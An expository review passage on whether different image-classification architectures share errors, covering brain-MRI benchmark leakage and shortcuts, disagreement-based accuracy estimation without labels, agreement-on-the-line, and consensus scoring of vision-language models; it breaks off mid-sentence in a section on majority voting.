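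The test has limits. No filter removes one cue perfectly, and shuffling adds artificial edges, which some training methods may have prepared a network to handle. The researchers also chose mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, which may favour that network before the cues are removed. The most important limit for studying shared errors is that they report accuracy but not which pictures each model gets wrong. If two models got the same picture right before shuffling and wrong afterwards, we could say that the same change caused both errors, though perhaps through different internal mechanisms.

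Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, found a case where the source of the problem is clearer. They trained ResNet-50s to detect prostate tumours in infrared images, where each pixel records ten bands of light that reflect the tissue's chemistry. These networks were right 76.4% of the time, compared with 83.9% for networks trained on ordinary colour images of the same tissue after staining.

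The researchers then averaged each infrared image into a single spectrum with no spatial detail and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, and 84% of its answers matched those of the network trained on full images. Cohen's kappa, calculated here from the answers, was 0.62, compared with 0.26 for the same test on stained tissue. The infrared network evidently made little use of spatial detail. The spectrum is a real sign of disease and not merely a shortcut, but relying on it so heavily made the network worse at detecting tumours that filled only a small part of the image.

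Changing the architecture helped little. ConvNeXt, Swin v2 and MLP-Mixer, a network with neither convolution nor attention, were 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the ResNet. Converting the infrared images into artificial stained images before training raised accuracy by 6.8 points, which suggests that the form of the data caused more of the problem than the architecture did. However, Oh and colleagues tested only the ResNet's use of cues in detail, so the other networks may have reached similar accuracy in another way. The estimates for those networks are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that extend 6 to 8.5 points on either side.

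### A task on which both architectures end up guessing

Natural images contain many cues at once. In *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed a task with only one relevant difference between its two classes. Each picture is an N×N grid of random black and white pixels with the outline of a square at its centre. The outline is complete in half of the pictures and has one pixel of the wrong colour in the other half, and the network has to tell the two kinds apart.

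As N grows, the outline gets longer but still has at most one wrong pixel. A square with sides of N/2 has 2N − 4 boundary pixels, which is 36 when N is 20 and 396 when N is 200. The researchers trained three ResNets and three ViTs at many sizes, with five random seeds each. They defined the collapse point as the size from which even the best of the five runs stayed below 70% accuracy.

| Training pictures per class | ResNets collapse at | ViTs collapse at |
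|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 53–61 | 37–44 |
| 10,000 | 80–92 | 50–61 |
| 20,000 | 120–149 | 65–69 |
| 40,000 | 181–209 | 68–89 |

Beyond these points, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of random guessing, and did not recover at any size tested. The ResNets could still tell a complete square from pure noise almost perfectly at all sizes, so they could detect the outline. Training accuracy stayed close to 100% well past the drop, which suggests that the networks were memorising pictures without learning a rule that works on new ones.

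Peng and colleagues attribute the collapse to a structural limit of current architectures, which they think fit local patterns without grasping the concept of a complete square. But the square is always in the same place, so a short program could solve the task at any size by checking whether all the boundary pixels have the same colour. The networks failed to learn this rule from the examples they had, but that doesn't prove they couldn't learn it. Almost every increase in the number of training pictures delayed the collapse, and the experiment stopped at 40,000 per class.

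The loss of visible detail may also have contributed. The researchers enlarged every picture to 224×224 pixels, so each original pixel became about 11 pixels wide when N was 20 but hardly more than one when N was 209. They also trained a small transformer on the unenlarged pictures, and it collapsed even earlier, at a size of 34 with 10,000 training pictures per class, so enlargement can't be the only cause. But unlike the other networks, this one had no pretraining, so its result doesn't show how much enlargement affected them.

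Both architectures can fail on large pictures without making the same errors. Two networks that guess independently are both wrong on about a quarter of the pictures, but their κ is zero. At some sizes the ViTs were already guessing while the ResNets were not, so a ResNet may have correctly classified many of the pictures that the ViTs got wrong. The experiment shows that both architectures have trouble learning the rule as pictures get larger, though ViTs start to fail at much smaller sizes. It doesn't show whether the two fail through the same internal mechanism.

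### Failure types in vision-language models

Companies that sell access to vision-language models usually don't let outsiders see the models' internal activations. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, therefore compared the types of mistakes made by three small commercial models: GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku. They asked each model 17,056 questions about photographs, each three times, and counted an error only if all three answers were wrong.

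In each pair of models, both models failed on 32–37% of the questions that at least one got wrong. If the two made the same number of errors, about half of each model's errors were shared. Another model, GPT-5, then assigned each error to one of twelve types, such as counting, spatial relations or missing knowledge. When two models failed on the same question, GPT-5 assigned both errors to the same type 71–76% of the time.

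Hou and colleagues conclude that models that fail together tend to fail for the same reason. The error types that GPT-5 assigned don't fully support this, because GPT-5 saw the question, the correct answer and its explanation along with the model's response. If the question is "How many birds are there?", GPT-5 may well label any wrong answer a counting error, whether the model overlooked a bird or mistook a leaf for one. In a further experiment, a small network that never saw the models' answers picked the two most likely error types for each failure, and GPT-5's label was one of them 73–78% of the time. This suggests that the labels depend largely on the question and picture rather than on what went wrong inside a particular model.

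The study also doesn't report how much agreement to expect by chance. With twelve equally common types, random labels would match about 8% of the time. But if 80% of each model's errors belonged to the same type, the labels would match at least 64% of the time even if the models' errors were unrelated. The types were unevenly distributed, but the study doesn't report their frequencies, so readers can't correct the 71–76% agreement for chance.

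The hints that give the paper its name come closer to testing causes. The researchers trained a small model to read each question and picture and write advice on avoiding a likely mistake, without giving away the answer. Adding this advice to the question significantly improved the accuracy of all three models, and the hint-writing model also helped models it had not been trained on. The same kind of help can therefore work across models, but a single hint may correct errors with different causes. Advice to look closely at each branch could help both a model that overlooked a bird and one that mistook a leaf for a bird.

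## Six architectures on brain scans

Researchers can trace shared errors further when they know where each image came from. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) compares six networks on a public collection of brain scans that other groups have also examined closely. The scans are single slices from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and the networks classify each one as showing a glioma, a meningioma, a pituitary tumour or no tumour.

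- **CNNs:** EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny.
- **Transformers:** Swin-V2-S and ViT-L/16.
- **Foundation models**, which learn from a very large collection before anyone adapts them to a task: DINOv2-L, trained on images alone, and MedSigLIP-448, trained on medical images with text.

Both foundation models are also ViTs, so four of the six networks are transformers. Asare trained every layer of each network on the same 4,523 images with a similar procedure, though the learning rate, batch size and image size varied.

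### Fifty-two errors in common

On the 1,600 test images, accuracy ranged from 94.5% to 95.6%. No two networks differed significantly after Asare corrected for 15 comparisons. All six were wrong on the same 52 images.

Each network made between 71 and 88 errors, or 79 on average, and about two thirds of a typical network's errors were common to all six. All six failed together on one image in 31. If their errors were independent, they would do so on about one in 70 million. Oracle accuracy, which counts an image as correct if at least one network classified it correctly, was 96.75%, only 1.2 percentage points above the best single network.

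For each pair of networks, Asare reports how many images only one of the two classified correctly, which is enough to calculate error consistency (κ). Three extra training runs of ConvNeXt and MedSigLIP, with a different image size or different settings, provide a baseline.

| Networks compared | Pairs | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Two CNNs | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two transformers | 6 | 0.72–0.86 |
| A CNN and a transformer | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
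| The same network with another image size or other settings | 3 | 0.74–0.86 |

Changing the architecture altered the errors about as much as retraining the same network differently did. Each network made only about 80 errors, so these values are too imprecise to rule out a small effect of architecture. But the highest κ, 0.89, was between ConvNeXt and MedSigLIP, which differ in architecture, pretraining, size and image resolution.

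The wrong answers matched less well. There were 69 images that both ConvNeXt and MedSigLIP got wrong. No two networks gave the same answer on more than 97.8% of the test images, so these two must have given different wrong answers on at least 19 of the 69.

### Which images all six got wrong

MedSigLIP made five errors outside the glioma class, so at least 47 of the 52 shared errors were on gliomas. The networks mostly misclassified gliomas as meningiomas, though some also labelled many of them "no tumour".

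The collection merges three older ones, Figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H, and Asare matched the images to their sources. The six networks were 98–99.7% accurate on images matched to Figshare but only 80–85% accurate on those matched to SARTAJ. Images matched to SARTAJ or Br35H make up only 41% of the test set but account for at least 46 of the 52 shared errors, since MedSigLIP made just six errors on the other images.

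*Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (Duong, Maswita and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a quantum circuit improves such classifiers, found a likely reason for Asare's 52 shared errors. In its nearly identical copy of the collection, all 1,400 training gliomas come from Figshare, but 76 of the 400 test gliomas are copies of SARTAJ images. The study's fine-tuned networks recognised only 46–62% of these 76 and mistook most of the others for meningiomas. The 76 probably include most of the 52 errors, although Asare does not identify those individually.

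These images may be mislabelled. According to Duong and colleagues, the collection's curator reported labelling problems among SARTAJ's gliomas and said that Figshare images had replaced them. The 76 in the test set evidently remained.

However, the curator came to suspect the labels partly because of classifiers' results. A description of an earlier release, reposted as *Brain Tumor MRI Dataset*, says the problem became apparent from other people's results and from models the curator had trained. If the models' failures are the reason for doubting the labels, wrong labels can't be an independent explanation of those failures. No radiologist has checked the 76 images, and Duong and colleagues say they cannot tell how many of the errors come from the models rather than the labels.

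The other explanation is that the networks learned what gliomas look like in the Figshare images. A glioma from a different source, with different contrast or a different viewing angle, may then resemble another class. Both explanations could be true.

### A combiner that corrected shared errors

Asare also tried stacking, in which a small model learns to combine the networks' probabilities into one answer. Asare fitted this model on validation images from the same folder as the training images. It reached 95.75% and classified only three more images correctly than the best network.

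Asare then fitted the combiner on the test set itself, training it on four fifths of the images and predicting the remaining fifth, in rotation. Duplicates and images known to come from the same patient stayed in the same fifth. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, or 1,560 of 1,600 images. Every network was wrong on 52 images, and at least one was right on the other 1,548, so the combiner must have corrected at least 12 of the 52 shared errors.

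The combiner can do this because it uses all the probabilities, including those of classes that no network chose. Suppose the networks typically give a SARTAJ glioma a 60% probability of being a meningioma and 30% of being a glioma, but give an actual meningioma over 95% for meningioma. Every network answers "meningioma" in both cases, but the combiner can learn that the less certain pattern usually goes with the label "glioma".

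Some of the shared errors were therefore systematic enough to predict. Asare attributes the gain to the combiner adapting to differences between the training and test folders. The combiner may not have become better at diagnosis. If the SARTAJ glioma labels are wrong, it learned to reproduce wrong labels.

### How much agreement comes from leakage

Data leakage occurs when a test set contains information that the models saw in training. Asare found a near-duplicate in the training folder for 569 of the 1,600 test images (36%). Asare first compared short numerical fingerprints of the images, then counted a pair as near-duplicates only if small versions of the two images had a correlation of at least 0.95. Of the 305 test images matched to Figshare, 296 came from patients who also had images in the training folder.

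On the 773 test images with neither problem, accuracy was 90.3–91.7%, about four percentage points lower than on the full test set. Most of the errors were on these images. EfficientNetV2-M made 67 of its 71 errors there, so at least 48 of the 52 shared errors were also there. On the other 827 images, no network made more than 13 errors.

Leakage thus helps the networks agree on correct answers, but it can't explain most of their shared errors. Removing the leaked images would also barely change κ. For ConvNeXt and MedSigLIP, κ would still be at least 0.87, compared with 0.89 on the full test set.

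Asare's search probably missed many copies because it did not include mirrored or rotated ones. When Duong and colleagues included these, the number of test images with a copy in the training set rose from 757 to 1,269, or 79% of the test images. Only 87 test images had neither a copy nor a known patient in the training set, and 74 of those were SARTAJ gliomas. Accuracy on a "clean" subset of this collection therefore partly measures how well a network classifies SARTAJ gliomas.

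To isolate the effect of leakage, Duong and colleagues trained the same networks on the same pool of images with two different splits. One split kept together only the duplicates found in their first search, and the other also kept together mirrored copies, rotated copies and images from the same patient. The stricter split lowered the accuracy of fine-tuned networks by 3.3–3.6 points, almost entirely on images that had been linked to the training set.

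Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*. They trained nine architectures, removed 460 test images that had a near-duplicate in the training set, and found that average accuracy rose by almost one percentage point. But they removed the images only from the test set, so the networks had still trained on other slices from many of the remaining patients. The removed images may also have been harder than the rest. Duong and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about leakage because it compares the same images under both splits. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) also found higher accuracy on Figshare when images from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets, but could not establish why.

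### The source as a shortcut

Even without duplicates, the networks could learn to recognise the source of an image. Asare matched 391 of the 400 tumour-free test images to Br35H, whereas most tumour images come from elsewhere.

Vangala and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on file properties, such as file size, image dimensions and compression settings. It separated tumour from no-tumour images with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 95.9%. A ResNet-50 given the images themselves reached 96.7%, and the best network reached 98.9%.

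The networks are not given the file properties, but differences in scanning and processing can leave traces in the pixels. The result shows that source and label are closely linked, but not that the networks used the link.

Asare tested one possible route by blacking out everything outside the brain, which lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 points. With the brain blacked out instead, the six networks scored 26–40%, where guessing would give 25%. The networks evidently relied mostly on the brain region, though that region can also carry signs of its source.

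Duong and colleagues covered the tumours in Figshare images with uniform grey. A simple classifier using features from pretrained CNNs was 87.3% accurate before the tumours were covered and 84.7% after, and it labelled only 0.3% of the covered tumours "no tumour". The grey patch still showed the tumour's location and size, which could help identify its type. But the classifier seems to have distinguished tumour scans from healthy ones mainly by something other than the tumour's appearance. If Asare's networks learned similar cues, their errors could match because different architectures exploit the same shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues proposed for ImageNet.

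### Different results outside the collection

Asare also tested the networks on a separately published dataset. *BDNeuro-MRI* (2026) reports 5,941 "leakage-free" scans from a hospital in Bangladesh. The cleaning it describes removes duplicates within the dataset. Asare compared an earlier version with the public collection and found that 72% of that version's images were near-duplicates of images in the collection, which left 1,675 for the outside test.

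| | Original test set | Outside images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 95.3% | 95.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 95.0% | 93.1% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| DINOv2-L | 94.8% | 92.7% |
| Swin-V2-S | 94.5% | 86.0% |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 95.4% | 77.6% |
| Equal average of all six | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Majority vote | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Stacking, fitted on validation images | 95.8% | 92.5% |
| Weighted average, fitted on validation images | 95.5% | 78.3% |

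Twelve of the 15 differences between networks were now significant. Architecture does not explain the ranking, since the best and worst networks are both ViTs.

Agreement on the original test set did not predict agreement on the outside images. ConvNeXt and MedSigLIP had the highest κ of any pair on the original images, but their accuracies on the outside images differ so much that κ can be at most 0.41. Asare does not report how much the six networks' errors overlap on the outside images, so pairs with similar accuracies may still share most of their errors.

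The ensembles gained almost nothing on the original test set, where the networks made largely the same errors. On the external images, the majority vote was wrong on only 84, compared with 375 for MedSigLIP, so the vote corrected at least 291 of MedSigLIP's errors. The weighted average failed because Asare had chosen its weights using the validation images, on which MedSigLIP was the most accurate network, at 99.4%, and so received 71% of the weight.

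In the outside test, Asare's search could again have missed mirrored copies, which would have resembled training images because training included random mirroring. The origin of the outside scans is also hard to verify, because many of them duplicate public images. The study as a whole has a single author and tested two-dimensional slices instead of complete scans. It also used only one training run per network, and another run might change the gaps between networks. On the original test set, changing only the batch size and image normalisation lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy by 1.7 points.

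### Heat maps that differ while the errors match

Asare used Grad-CAM to make heat maps of the regions that supported a given class. The method takes the feature maps from a late layer, weights each by how strongly the class score responds to it, and adds them up. For 40 images, Asare measured how much of the heat fell in the outer 10% of the picture:

| Network | Heat at the border | Heat in the brain |
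|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.5% | 98.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 3.9% | 91.6% |
| Swin-V2-S | 0.8% | 96.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 32.9% | 51.7% |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 35.2% | 49.8% |
| DINOv2-L | 41.5% | 40.4% |

ViT-L/16 does not appear to have depended on the border. Blacking out the background lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 points, less than the 0.9 points ConvNeXt lost, and the two networks have a κ of 0.85. This is evidence against the idea that the three ViT-based networks relied on the border and the others on the brain.

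A strip 10% wide along each side covers 36% of a square image, so the 33–42% of heat found there is about what an even spread would produce. These maps may therefore be diffuse rather than focused on the border. Attention also mixes information between patches, so heat at the border may reflect evidence from elsewhere in the image. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, has a map more like those of the CNNs.

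Asare also tested the same networks by covering one small square of the image at a time and recording how far the probability of the correct class fell. The results were very different from those of Grad-CAM. By this test, DINOv2 depended on the tumour more than any other network, even though it had the least Grad-CAM heat there, only 1.3%.

The maps also provide little evidence about the 52 shared errors. Asare measured the heat on tumours using outlines drawn by experts, which exist only for Figshare images, and the networks classified almost all of those images correctly. Connecting the maps to the shared errors would require making maps for the 52 images and then testing whether covering the highlighted regions changes the networks' answers.

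### Shared failures on livers and skin

On liver scans, different architectures did fail together outside their training data. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained a CNN, a transformer and a Mamba-type network on scans from the same 103 patients to outline each tumour rather than name it. On 133 patients from two other datasets, two of the three networks performed equivalently, and all three failed on the same patients.

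Tumour size affected performance more than architecture did. The networks missed small tumours in about two-thirds of cases but outlined large ones reliably. Almost none of the training scans contained small tumours, but about a third of the outside scans did. All the training patients had also received a treatment that changes how tumours look on a scan, while most of the outside patients had not.

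Nobody has yet shown the shared errors on the brain scans to specialists, but Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) did this for skin images in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*. They trained five CNNs and collected the images that all five got wrong. There were significantly more of these than expected by chance. Six dermatologists then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that all five networks had classified correctly, without seeing the labels.

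| | Difficult images | Images all five got right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of the dermatologists' majority with the label (Cohen's kappa) | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among the dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Unlike κ, both statistics here compare the diagnoses themselves. The low agreement suggests that many of the difficult images don't show enough for a confident diagnosis, or that their labels are wrong. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because they were blurred or otherwise of low quality. The comparison exaggerates how unusual the difficult images are, because the other group contains only images that every network got right.

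## Estimating accuracy from agreement without labels

A hospital that installs an image classifier usually has plenty of its own scans but few expert labels to test it on. Several methods estimate accuracy without labels by measuring how often models agree with one another. These methods work well on many image collections, but only if the models' shared errors stay within certain limits, which no one can confirm from the models' answers alone.

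### Two training runs that disagree about as often as each errs

Two classifiers that each get 200 of 1,000 images wrong could disagree on anywhere from none to 400 of them, depending on how their errors overlap. In the earlier example of misclassification agreement, they share 120 errors and give the same wrong answer on 66 of those. They therefore disagree on the 160 images that only one classifier gets right and on the 54 that both get wrong in different ways. The total is 214, close to the 200 errors each classifier makes.

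Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that real networks often come close to this balance. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture, mostly ResNets, on sets of small pictures such as CIFAR-10. Earlier work had found a match between disagreement and error for networks trained on separate images. Jiang and colleagues found that it nearly held even when both networks learned from the same images. These are their averages for ResNet-18s trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures:

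| What differs between the two networks | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and random start | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Random start | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Disagreement also tracked the small differences in error between networks of different widths, depths and training settings.

The researchers then tested ResNet-50s on PACS, which shows the same seven classes in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Networks pretrained on ImageNet trained on one style and then classified images in the others. Disagreement roughly matched error for most combinations of training and test styles, but not when networks trained on photographs classified cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches classified photographs.

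### Why disagreement can equal error

Imagine training a very large number of copies of a network. On a given image, a share p_k of them answers class k. Two copies picked at random both answer k with probability p_k², so

expected disagreement = 1 − Σ p_k²

A copy is right when its answer matches the label. Across all images that divide the copies in the same way,

expected error = 1 − Σ p_k · P(label = k)

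The two are equal if the shares are calibrated, meaning that P(label = k) = p_k. For example, an answer that 80% of the copies give is right 80% of the time.

If 80% of the copies answer "dog" and 20% answer "wolf" on each of 1,000 images, the expected disagreement between two random copies is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. If the shares are calibrated, 800 of the images show dogs and 200 show wolves. A random copy is wrong on 20% of the dogs and 80% of the wolves, so its expected error is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

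Disagreement matches error only on average. For each dog, disagreement (0.32) is higher than error (0.20), and for each wolf it is lower than error (0.80). Jiang and colleagues point to the same kind of balance in real data, where disagreement is higher than error on many images and lower on many others.

They also proved that the gap between average disagreement and average error can't exceed a measure of calibration error. To calculate this measure, they group answers by the share of networks that give them and compare that share with how often the answers are right. For the networks in the table, the limit was 4 to 10 percentage points, while the actual gap was 1 to 3. The theory doesn't fully explain why a single pair of networks estimates error so well, since the shares from only two networks are poorly calibrated.

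### When most of the models are wrong

Suppose 90% of the models give the same wrong answer to an image and 10% give the right one. Expected disagreement is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, but expected error is 0.90. The method still works if the minority is right on one in ten images with this split, as it is when the models are calibrated. If the minority is right more often than that, the method underestimates error. In the extreme case, all the models give the same wrong answer, and disagreement is zero.

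On Asare's brain scans, the two networks with the highest agreement gave different answers on only about 2.2% of the test images, yet each of the six networks was wrong on at least 4.4%. Using disagreement to estimate error would have understated this pair's error rates by at least half.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of more accurate language models tend to agree more often when both are wrong. If image models follow the same pattern, estimates based on disagreement could miss a growing share of their errors as the models improve.

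### Checking calibration requires labels

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Knowing whether disagreement equals error on new images requires knowing whether the shares are calibrated on those images. Measuring that calibration requires labels, and someone who has the labels can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after reading a draft of the objection.

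Kirsch and Gal also simplify the result by treating the shares of models giving each answer, p_k, as the probabilities of a single model. If those probabilities are correct, a model that samples its answers from them will be wrong with probability 1 − Σ p_k², which is also the expected disagreement between two such models. Expected disagreement is therefore an accurate estimate of the error rate only if the probabilities are correct.

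One can estimate accuracy without labels by assuming that calibration is as good on new images as on familiar ones. Kirsch and Gal found that this did not hold for 25 CNNs trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The pattern was similar on PACS for a group of ResNets, ConvNeXts and three kinds of transformer, so mixing architectures did not keep the group calibrated.

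Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement in these experiments. Disagreement can therefore help estimate error even when the two aren't equal, if their relationship is known.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Earlier research had shown that when many models' accuracy on familiar images is plotted against their accuracy on a new kind of image, the points often fall on a straight line. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted the agreement between pairs of models in the same way. When accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with almost the same slope and height, so the agreement line can be used to estimate the accuracy line.

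The lines are straight only after a transformation called the probit, written Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. The simplest version of the method has three steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on familiar images and on new ones.
2. Fit a line to the transformed values, which gives a slope a and an intercept b.
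3. Take a model's known accuracy on familiar images and calculate Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy) + b), where Φ reverses the transformation.

For the newer test set ImageNetV2, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a model that is 80% accurate on ImageNet, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.842, so the estimated accuracy on ImageNetV2 is Φ(0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274) = Φ(0.544), or 70.7%. The line fitted to the models' real accuracies gives 68.7%.

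A refined version also uses how often the model being evaluated agrees with each of the others on the new images. Each pair of models gives one equation for the sum of their two unknown accuracies, so three or more models provide enough equations to solve for each accuracy.

Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of networks, including ResNets, DenseNets, EfficientNets, VGGs and ViTs, and paired models across architectures. The table compares the refined method with using agreement directly as the accuracy estimate. R² measures how closely the points follow a line, and a value of 1 is a perfect fit.

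| New images | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Average error of the refined method | Average error if agreement is taken as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 points | 6.7 points |
| CIFAR-10 pictures with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10.2, a newer CIFAR-10 test set | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Satellite images from other years | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
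| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 6.8 |

The method fails on the wildlife and tissue images, where neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line closely. Users can plot agreement without labels, so they can treat a poor fit as a warning. The match between the two lines seems specific to neural networks. For random forests, AdaBoost and other older methods, the agreement line had a different slope or height from the accuracy line.

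This method can still work when models share errors, because it assumes that agreement and accuracy change in the same way between familiar and new images, not that they are equal. A mistake that the models share only on the new images can violate this assumption. If a new hospital's scanner leaves a mark that every model takes for disease, the models may agree as often as before while their accuracy falls. The agreement points could still lie on a perfect line, so there would be no warning that the estimate is wrong. Baek and colleagues did not see this in their tests, but they have not proved that it can't happen.

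### A larger test with 29 datasets

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested agreement-on-the-line and nine other methods on 29 datasets, 27 of them made up of images. They measured how well each method ranked models of different architectures by accuracy, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one. The agreement method exceeded 0.7 on 20 datasets, more than any other method, but it failed badly on some of the rest:

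| Dataset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| ObjectNet (everyday objects from unusual angles) | 0.973 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.508 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.197 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | −0.530 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | −0.637 |

On the last two, the models that the method ranked highest tended to be the worst. Mixing architectures didn't prevent this. Of the 30 models tested on the chest X-rays, 15 were ResNet-50s and 15 were ViTs.

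Yu and colleagues suspect that misleading correlations in the training images cause failures like the one on CheXpert, where the test images all come from ill women, a group the models handled poorly. When the researchers split PACS by class instead, which produces groups with weaker misleading correlations, the method worked again, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.92.

The number of classes may also matter. CheXpert has only two, so two models that are both wrong always agree. If their errors are independent, two models agree on 68% of the images when both are 80% accurate, 50% when both are 50% accurate, and 68% when both are 20% accurate. When accuracy is below 50%, higher agreement means lower accuracy, which could produce a reversed ranking on a group that most models get wrong. PACS has seven classes, so its better results don't rule out this explanation.

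Good rankings did not require good calibration. The method ranked models better on microscope images of cells (0.979) than on the artistic pictures in ImageNet-R (0.926), even though calibration was much worse on the cell images. But a ranking can be perfect even if every estimated accuracy is 20 points too high, so a hospital could not rely on this test alone to decide whether a model is safe to use.

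### Checking single images with a second model

The methods described so far estimate accuracy over a whole dataset. Agreement can also help find individual errors, and a second model that differs from the first seems to work better for this. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that a checking model of similar size but different architecture was enough to detect errors in language models' answers to knowledge questions.

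Gupta and Singla (2026), in *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, compared pairs of similar and dissimilar models on images. Their main model, a CNN called YOLOv8n-Seg, outlines polyps in colonoscopy images. A second model outlines the same image, and the overlap between the two outlines serves as a score for how far to trust the first. They counted a YOLOv8n-Seg outline as a failure if its overlap with an expert's outline was below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

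The reported figures are the probability that a failed outline gets a lower agreement score than a successful one, where guessing would give 0.5. The probability was 0.923 using a retrained copy of the CNN, 0.960 using SegFormer, a transformer, and only 0.863 using MedSAM, another model with a different architecture. MedSAM was not an independent check because it needs a box showing where to look, and that box came from the main model's output.

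Much of the retrained copy's success depends on a scoring rule that gives two empty outlines an agreement of zero. Every picture contained a polyp, but on 130 of the 1,223 pictures both CNNs found none. The rule counts these shared errors as detected failures, and they make up 55% of the main model's 236 failures. Scoring them as full agreement would lower the copy's result from 0.923 to about 0.39, according to a calculation from the published counts. The rule makes sense if every picture contains a polyp, but in a real examination many don't, and two empty outlines would often be correct.

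SegFormer, the transformer, shared far fewer of these misses. The main model found nothing in 202 of the original 1,248 pictures, and SegFormer also found nothing in 25 of those. The researchers removed those 25 before the comparison. When they left out all pictures with an empty outline, SegFormer still did better than the copy (0.876 against 0.783), though the remaining pictures were not quite the same for both. SegFormer also differs from the CNN in pretraining, image size and how it produces an outline, so attention may not be the reason for its advantage.

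### Four vision-language models and an eye chart

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) scored models against their own consensus, the most common answer. The study tested Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, each in a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode. Six eye charts each had 61 copies of the letter E, and the models had to say which way each E pointed. On four of these charts, all the letters pointed the same way, with one chart for each direction. The other two mixed the directions. A seventh chart with ordinary letters served as a control.

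Across the eight combinations of model and mode, agreement with the consensus tracked accuracy almost exactly (r = 0.998):

| Model, fast mode | Agreement with consensus | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Grok | 67.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemini | 44.2% | 43.0% |

A model's agreement with itself was far less useful. Gemini in fast mode gave the same answer for every letter on 96% of the charts with a single direction, but that answer was often wrong.

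If the consensus is always right, agreement with it equals accuracy. The correlation therefore mainly shows that the consensus was right on nearly all of these charts. The study collected 50,420 answers, but this is less evidence than it seems, because four of the charts have only one correct answer each, repeated 61 times.

On the chart with upward-pointing letters, the result could easily have been different. With the eight combinations weighted equally, about 50% of the answers were correct. Claude mostly answered "down", and Gemini was almost always wrong too. Without GPT, only about 34% would have been correct, and another direction might have become the consensus.

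Each model also helped form the consensus it was scored against, which raises its agreement. Wasif and colleagues consider the effect small, but note that leaving out the model being scored would widen the gap between agreement and accuracy.

Agreement can also reflect a bias that several models share. When Grok and Gemini were wrong, they mostly answered "right", the direction an ordinary E points. On the chart where every letter points right, a model with this bias agrees with the consensus and scores well even if it can't read the letters.

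A stronger shared bias could give less accurate models higher agreement scores. Suppose three of four models answered "right" for every letter on the four single-direction charts, and the fourth read every letter correctly. The consensus would be "right" on all four charts. The three biased models would have 100% agreement with the consensus but 25% accuracy, while the fourth would have 25% agreement and 100% accuracy. Wasif and colleagues recommend checking which direction each model favours before trusting the consensus. But they identified these preferences from the models' errors, using correct answers that someone without labels would not have.

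## Seventeen vision-language models voting

Whether to trust a consensus like the one on the eye charts depends on how the voters' errors overlap. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the classic argument for voting, assumes that the errors are independent, so they overlap only by chance. If so, and if every voter is right more than half the time on a question with two possible answers, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

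### Five models, with and without a shared mistake

Suppose five models answer yes-or-no questions about a set of images. Each is 80% accurate and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are right, which happens with probability

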